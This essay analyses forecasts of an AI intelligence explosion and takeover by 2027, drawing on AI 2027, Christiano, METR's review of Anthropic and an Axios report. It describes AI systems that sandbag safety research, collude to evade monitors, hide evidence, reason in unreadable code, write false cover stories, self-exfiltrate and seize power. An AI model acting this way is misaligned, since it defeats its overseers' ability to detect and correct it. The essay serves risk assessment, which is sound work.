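The longest training runs take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and adding researchers does not shorten them. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the time one cycle of AI improvement takes, which he calls the generation time, limits how explosive growth can be. If each generation takes a fixed three months, capabilities can't become infinite by any finite date, however large each improvement is. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

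The takeoff in *AI 2027* leaves time for only one such run. To keep to the schedule, the company would have to train new models much faster or reach superintelligence by improving a model it had already trained.

Companies can keep adding abilities to a finished model through reinforcement learning and better tools, and more efficient training can let a shorter run reach the same level. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far these methods can go. Ord's result also leaves room for very fast growth, since four generations in a year could still change the world if each brought a much larger gain than the one before. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt a takeoff of a few months, but it gives little reason to doubt one of a year or two.

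### Naam's threshold

Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5–10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. He used the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which a loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this with what has happened since early 2025. As the index rose 16 points, Anthropic's engineers went from little or no benefit to a reported fourfold speedup. Even if that figure is accurate, the speedup grew by only 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09).

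METR's November findings do not raise this number, because they show a larger gain in capabilities as well as a larger uplift. Anthropic's index rose by about 29 points in a year. If its labour uplift rose from 1.3 to 4 over the same year, research effort would have grown under Greenblatt's formula by a factor of (4 / 1.3)^0.55, or 1.86. That is about 2% per index point, a seventh of what the loop needs and in the middle of Naam's range. An increase to 12, the figure from the staff polls, would give about 4% per point.

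The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on r. It assumes an r of 1, and would fall to about 8% if r were 1.89. But the best reply to Naam is that the gain from each point should increase as AI takes over more of the work. If people do half of the tasks and AI takes over a tenth of those, people can work about 11% faster on the rest. If people do only a tenth of the tasks and AI takes over half of those, they can work twice as fast. A loop can therefore look weak until shortly before it becomes strong. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain has been increasing lately, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

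Their model also suggests when that might happen. They cite research implying that each point on the index is equivalent to having 15–30% more AI workers. At 30%, the loop reaches the threshold once a company spends about half of its research budget on running AI researchers. At 15%, even spending the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share. OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but it didn't give the starting figure.

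Smith summarises Naam's other arguments. One was that there was no sign yet of faster progress, but that argument is out of date now that METR has published its report. Another was that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and chips. In November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion, finding that progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. This is compatible with METR's findings, because a company can go faster while paying more for each step. Naam says he may turn out to be one more forecaster who underestimated AI.

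### From AI research to everything else

A loop that keeps accelerating might still improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. The researchers think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields.

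Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research is not enough for superintelligence. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, so an automated laboratory could keep raising its scores while the abilities they were supposed to represent lagged behind. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's readers, made the related objection that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into something a machine can optimise without cheating.

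Data may be scarce in these fields. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. Models can generate their own training data for mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Data on teaching, managing or running a political campaign would be even harder to get, since results take months to appear and nobody can repeat the same situation to see what went wrong.

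Patel has the most developed answer. Companies do have checkable measures of general ability, starting with pretraining loss. They could also test how fast an AI masters a video game that is new to it, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Methods also spread beyond the tasks they were invented for. Researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for writing and images. Public training datasets improved mainly because machine-learning researchers got better at filtering text and generating synthetic text, and an automated researcher could do both without expertise in other fields.

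This is a convincing answer to the claim that narrow research can produce only narrow AI, but it is less convincing about timing. The improvements he describes took people years, yet he expects the equivalent of all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 within one year. Better filtering also cannot supply knowledge that nobody wrote down. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in fuzzy tasks plausible, though he says he has not thought about it enough to argue the point.

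Practical friction could also slow the loop. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that repetition and waste will grow as companies add more agents. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate how progress can stall with an example in which two necessary processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even making that process free would only halve the total cost. But AI could then move on to the other process if it has the necessary skills.

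Paul Christiano questions whether AI needs broad ability to be extremely powerful. In Patel's interview, he argued that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have little chance of competing with. If he is right, AI could become extremely powerful without ever meeting the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence.

The philosopher Dan Williams is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) he says that none of their arguments is decisive and that the strongest concern only how fast and how far AI will go. The objections here fit that description, since each gives a reason for the step to take longer than a few months but none shows that it will not happen.

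### Does mathematics tell us anything?

AI's success in mathematics supports the first half of Patel's argument. AI went from doing arithmetic unreliably to solving famous problems in about three years. Patel expects it to succeed in AI research the same way, by being extremely persistent and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

It supports the second half much less. If skill in mathematics transferred easily to fuzzier work, the models that made the breakthroughs of 2026 should also have become excellent at other things. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. METR found similar limits when it asked models to design evaluations or judge philosophical arguments. GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, but its developers also trained it with more computing power and on many other kinds of task, so nobody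 can tell how much of its ability elsewhere came from mathematics.

The past year therefore looks like the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Because research includes a lot of checkable work, this acceleration makes a SAR in 2027 more believable, but it doesn't make superintelligence in the same year much more believable.

### What to watch in 2027

| Observation | Favours a fast takeoff | Favours a slower one |
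|---|---|---|
| Gain in research productivity per index point | Rises towards 15% | Stays at a few percent |
| Share of research budget spent on running AI | Passes half | Levels off because experiments need the money |
| Ideas tested in small experiments | Keep working in full-size training runs | Often fail at full size |
| Time between generations of models | Falls to weeks | Stays at several months |
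| Work without checkable answers | Improves soon after AI research speeds up | Improves only where companies gather new data |

The speed of progress alone would not settle the argument in time. In the model with b = 1, starting at today's pace, six months of fully automated research would produce 1.4 doublings with k = 1.2 and 1.3 with k = 0.8. The first path leads to an explosion and the second fades out, but no benchmark could reliably detect such a small difference. To tell them apart during 2027, outsiders would need the companies' unpublished figures for the labour and computing power behind each improvement.

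## Test the step from superintelligence to catastrophe

Superintelligence in 2027 would not by itself mean a catastrophe in 2027. The AI would have to pursue goals that conflict with people's goals, gain enough power to achieve them, and overcome anyone who tried to stop it, which could take years. Mowshowitz separates six dates that people tend to treat as one, including when an AI first has a given capability, when the point of no return passes, when a takeover is visible to everyone, and when nobody is left alive.

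### From lost control to extinction

The race ending of *AI 2027* gives dates for most of these events. Kokotajlo and colleagues trace the disaster to how OpenBrain trains Agent-4. Most of the training rewards success at hard tasks, and a small part rewards honesty. Where nobody can check the answer, the training rewards claims that only look honest as much as honest ones. Agent-4 ends up with drives to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and prevent anyone from shutting it down, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects.

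The safety team finds warning signs. Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise is added to it, as if the noise had disrupted a deliberate effort to do that work badly. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception. But the probes sometimes give false alarms and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4. Most of the older models that monitor Agent-5 are too weak to catch it, and Agent-4, which also monitors it, is cooperating with it.

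Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It gives officials excellent advice, lobbies well and keeps alarming evidence from the committee. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

| Date | Event in the race ending |
|---|---|
| November 2027 | OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company, and the United States turns down China's offer of a pause |
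| December 2027 | Superintelligence arrives, and people probably have their last plausible chance to keep control |
| Mid-2028 | OpenBrain has released Agent-5 to the public, and the US military is coming to rely on it |
| End of 2028 | Factories under AI management make a million robots a month |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits their aims |
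| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors |

In the scenario, about thirty months pass between the last chance to keep control and the deaths, so "doomsday in 2027" misstates it. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarised it more accurately on its podcast as "AGI by 2027 and AI takeover by 2030". The takeover only becomes obvious in 2030. By then people have had no real say for more than two years, although most are richer and healthier than ever and believe that the AI is on their side.

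The point of no return is hard to date even within the story. In December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it waits because people could probably still shut it down. They lose control because they no longer see a reason to use the off switch, and the narrator recognises the moment only in hindsight. That moment comes at the end of the year, so a delay of a month or two at any earlier step would move it into 2028.

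The story also depends on several human decisions. Two members could have reversed the committee's 6–4 vote by changing sides. The president rejects a treaty that most of the American public would support discussing. Later, the generals remove people from military decisions despite being uneasy about it. The scenario explains each choice by fear of China, which is believable, but the story requires people to make the wrong choice every time, and that is less likely than any one of those choices.

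### Christiano's faster path

Paul Christiano describes a takeover that would need much less time, which the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. In this scenario, a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself onto outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the internet and overthrow the US government.

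The argument begins with the feedback loop in AI research, which may lead to superintelligence within a year. Christiano thinks developers would quite likely lose control of their systems at some point in such a rapid intelligence explosion. They can fix cases where a model earns its reward without doing what they wanted, and build better graders. Patel reports that Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models, but doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The companies mostly hope that AI will solve the problem for them during the explosion.

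He also doubts that they would stop in time. He says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong. He calls it an urgent priority to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. He wants someone to investigate these possibilities, but by his own estimates, a year without superintelligence or a takeover is still the most likely outcome.

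Mowshowitz notes that Christiano might have described much the same world ten years ago, except for the timing. Constantin reports that his view changed because of METR's findings at Anthropic and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Both are evidence about how soon very powerful AI might exist, but they provide little evidence about whether it would try to take over or would succeed. His case for those steps therefore still rests on argument, as it did before 2026.

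The fast path is least convincing after the coup. An AI that overthrew a government in 2027 would still need people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips. In *AI 2027*, the AIs spend more than two years building robots before they attack. The AIs in Christiano's scenario might instead pay or threaten people to keep working. That would be a catastrophe by most definitions, and Christiano warns in Patel's episode that "it would be hard for humanity to recover". But AIs that depended on human workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive, so even this path gives little support to a forecast of extinction in 2027.

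### Does intelligence bring power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind both stories. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric motors instead of just replacing the steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, and most slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous.

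The main reply is that a takeover could happen before hospitals and law firms adopt AI. In the race ending, access to Agent-5 is expensive and restricted until 2028, by which time people have lost control. The AI needs only one company and a few powerful officials. AI companies also adopt their own models far faster than anyone else, as the sharp rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research suggests. Slow adoption elsewhere is a good reason to doubt forecasts of an automated economy by 2029, but it offers little protection against an AI that takes over the company that built it.

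Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument is harder to answer. They distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, yet people have become far more powerful through tools, knowledge and institutions. A brilliant AI without money, machines or authority could do little, so society can limit the danger by controlling what AI can access. Developers can monitor systems, build in emergency stops and grant only the permissions each task requires. They also doubt that anyone would trust an AI with important decisions before it had proved reliable in less important ones.

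In *AI 2027*, however, Agent-5 does prove reliable. It gives good advice for months, and before releasing it OpenBrain produces a formal argument that it would always refuse malicious requests. But an AI with hidden aims would have good reason to behave well while it still needed people's trust, so a good record is weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer did. The record would be stronger evidence if researchers could test the AI in situations it could not tell apart from real opportunities to seize power.

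According to Patel, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo also disagreed in their debate about how well future AIs would treat people and how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. Today's behaviour is fairly weak evidence for the optimists, because *AI 2027* also begins with fairly nice AI. Agent-2 is "mostly aligned", Agent-3 is dishonest but not hostile, and only Agent-4 becomes hostile, as a result of heavier training. Both the optimists and Kokotajlo would therefore expect current models to be pleasant. The optimists would have better evidence if much more capable models still behaved well after much more training on difficult tasks.

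Narayanan and Kapoor's case against mass deaths in 2027 or 2028 is strong, because to kill everyone and survive afterwards, an AI would need factories and robots that do not exist. Their case is weaker against an AI taking control of an AI company's own computers, where it already has broad permissions and its developers want to give it more.

### Safe because they are weak

The best outside assessment of the danger from current models is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which covers Anthropic's models as of July 2026. Anthropic had claimed that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's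 safeguards and alignment training.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples Anthropic left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but made no redactions.

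A model that is safe because it is weak becomes less safe as it improves. If Anthropic's models keep improving twice as fast as before, METR's reassurance will hold for only half as long, unless the safeguards catch up. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it would be hard to tell whether they had, because good scores on companies' published alignment benchmark results may only mean that training has taught the models to game the benchmarks. She finds it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for a period of months.

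*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November, draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased models can be released safely. According to the report, the models have been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

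Mills also attributes the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models. Häggström describes the start of Christiano's scenario as a much larger version of that incident.

In the *AI 2027* story, OpenBrain's models stop reasoning in written words in March 2027 and switch to an internal code that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models already show less of their work, and sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If the sources are right, developers are losing honest, readable reasoning, one of their best safeguards, even without a switch to an internal code.

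The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Escaping restrictions during tests also doesn't show that a model has the goal of taking over a government, since a model can do much the same when cheating to finish a task. Mills adds that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. The report is good evidence that control is lagging behind capability at the two leading companies, but it doesn't establish how far behind.

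### What a slowdown would do to the dates

All of these forecasts change if developers deliberately slow down. Nikola Jurkovic, one of METR's three reviewers, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) concludes that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause, or much slower development, within six to twelve months.

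Christiano makes a narrower proposal, that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. Constantin reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. If a company discovered that its AI was dangerous and slowed down, a rival government could steal the model and continue developing it. Better security would therefore make a later pause much less risky.

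Cotra's figures for the pace of progress allow a rough estimate of the delay. If algorithms used to provide half of all progress and now improve three times as fast, they now provide 75% of it (1.5 of every 2 units). If work on algorithms stopped, growth in computing power alone would sustain progress at a quarter of its present speed.

| Stop on algorithm work from January 2027 | Progress lost | A SAR due in September 2027 arrives |
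|---|---|---|
| None | None | September 2027 |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | January 2028 |
| 12 months | 9 months | June 2028 |

Even the shorter stop would delay this SAR past 2027. The calculation assumes that every leading company takes part and that none uses saved ideas to catch up quickly afterwards. If only one company stopped, the date would depend on its nearest rival. OpenBrain's leaders argue against pausing Agent-4 for this reason, because nine months is a long time when the competition is two months behind.

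A slowdown would also make each later step less dangerous, because researchers would have more time to study one generation of models before the next arrived, and governments would have more time to react. But the benefit depends on how people use that time. A company that used it only to acquire chips might advance faster than before once the slowdown ended.

So far the companies have taken limited steps. Cotra wrote in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents with misaligned models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Sam Altman praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits.

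A company that slows its releases can still use its newest models for its own research, and some people inside and outside the companies want to keep future frontier models internal. That would protect the public from misuse, but an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and both *AI 2027* and Christiano expect the trouble to start inside the companies.

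In October, the debate in Washington was still about draft laws. Anthropic had been circulating a bill that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act. Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Jurkovic thinks campaigners should concentrate on the companies and on California. He recommends pressing the federal government for a pause only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face hack happens within six months. Christiano thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admits few people share his view.

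### Multiplying the steps

The chance that people lose control by the end of 2027 can be written as a chain:

P(loss of control) = P(SAR) × P(TED-AI, given a SAR) × P(loss of control, given TED-AI)

Each event has to happen by 31 December 2027, and each factor is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. The table applies the chain to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's views. Neither has published all three numbers, so most of the values are assumptions chosen to fit what they or their colleagues have said.

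| Factor | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 70% (assumed; his group says above 50%) | 15% (assumed) |
| TED-AI, given a SAR | 71% (assumed, to match his group's forecast) | 33% (assumed, to match his forecast) |
| Loss of control, given TED-AI | 30% (derived from Christiano) | 30% (derived from Christiano) |
| All three | 15% | 1.5% |

Multiplying the first two factors gives the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. For Kokotajlo this is 50%, the middle of his group's range of 35–65%. Erdil gives an intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over three years, which is about 5% a year if the risk is spread evenly.

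The third factor is Christiano's 10% risk of takeover divided by his one-third chance of superintelligence. It could be too low, because he allowed for precautions in the 10% but not in the one-third. It could also be too high, because an AI that arrived in November would have only a few weeks to take control before the deadline. The chain also leaves out takeovers by AI that falls short of TED-AI, which Christiano considers possible.

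With the same third factor for both men, the tenfold gap between their forecasts comes entirely from when they expect the AI to arrive. Their probabilities for the SAR differ by a factor of 4.7, and their probabilities for the step from there to TED-AI differ by a factor of about 2. That split depends on the guess that Erdil gives a SAR a 15% chance. If he gave it 30%, his second factor would have to be 17% to match his forecast, and the step from automated research to TED-AI would account for more of the gap. This would fit his doubts about a shortage of chips. Asking him for his probability of a SAR in 2027 would show which split is right.

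A different sceptic could accept Kokotajlo's 50% for TED-AI but agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that intelligence doesn't easily turn into power. If they then put the chance of losing control within the year at 1%, their overall estimate would be 0.5%, lower than Erdil's. Another report of faster research at Anthropic should raise Erdil's estimate but hardly change this one, while a serious attempt by an AI to seize control of its own company should mainly raise the other sceptic's.

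A 25% chance that companies or governments delay the SAR past the end of 2027 would lower all of these totals, taking Kokotajlo's from 15% to about 11% and Erdil's from 1.5% to about 1.1%. The chance of mass deaths in 2027 would be far smaller still, because the AI would have to attack within weeks of gaining control, before it had robots to keep its data centres running.
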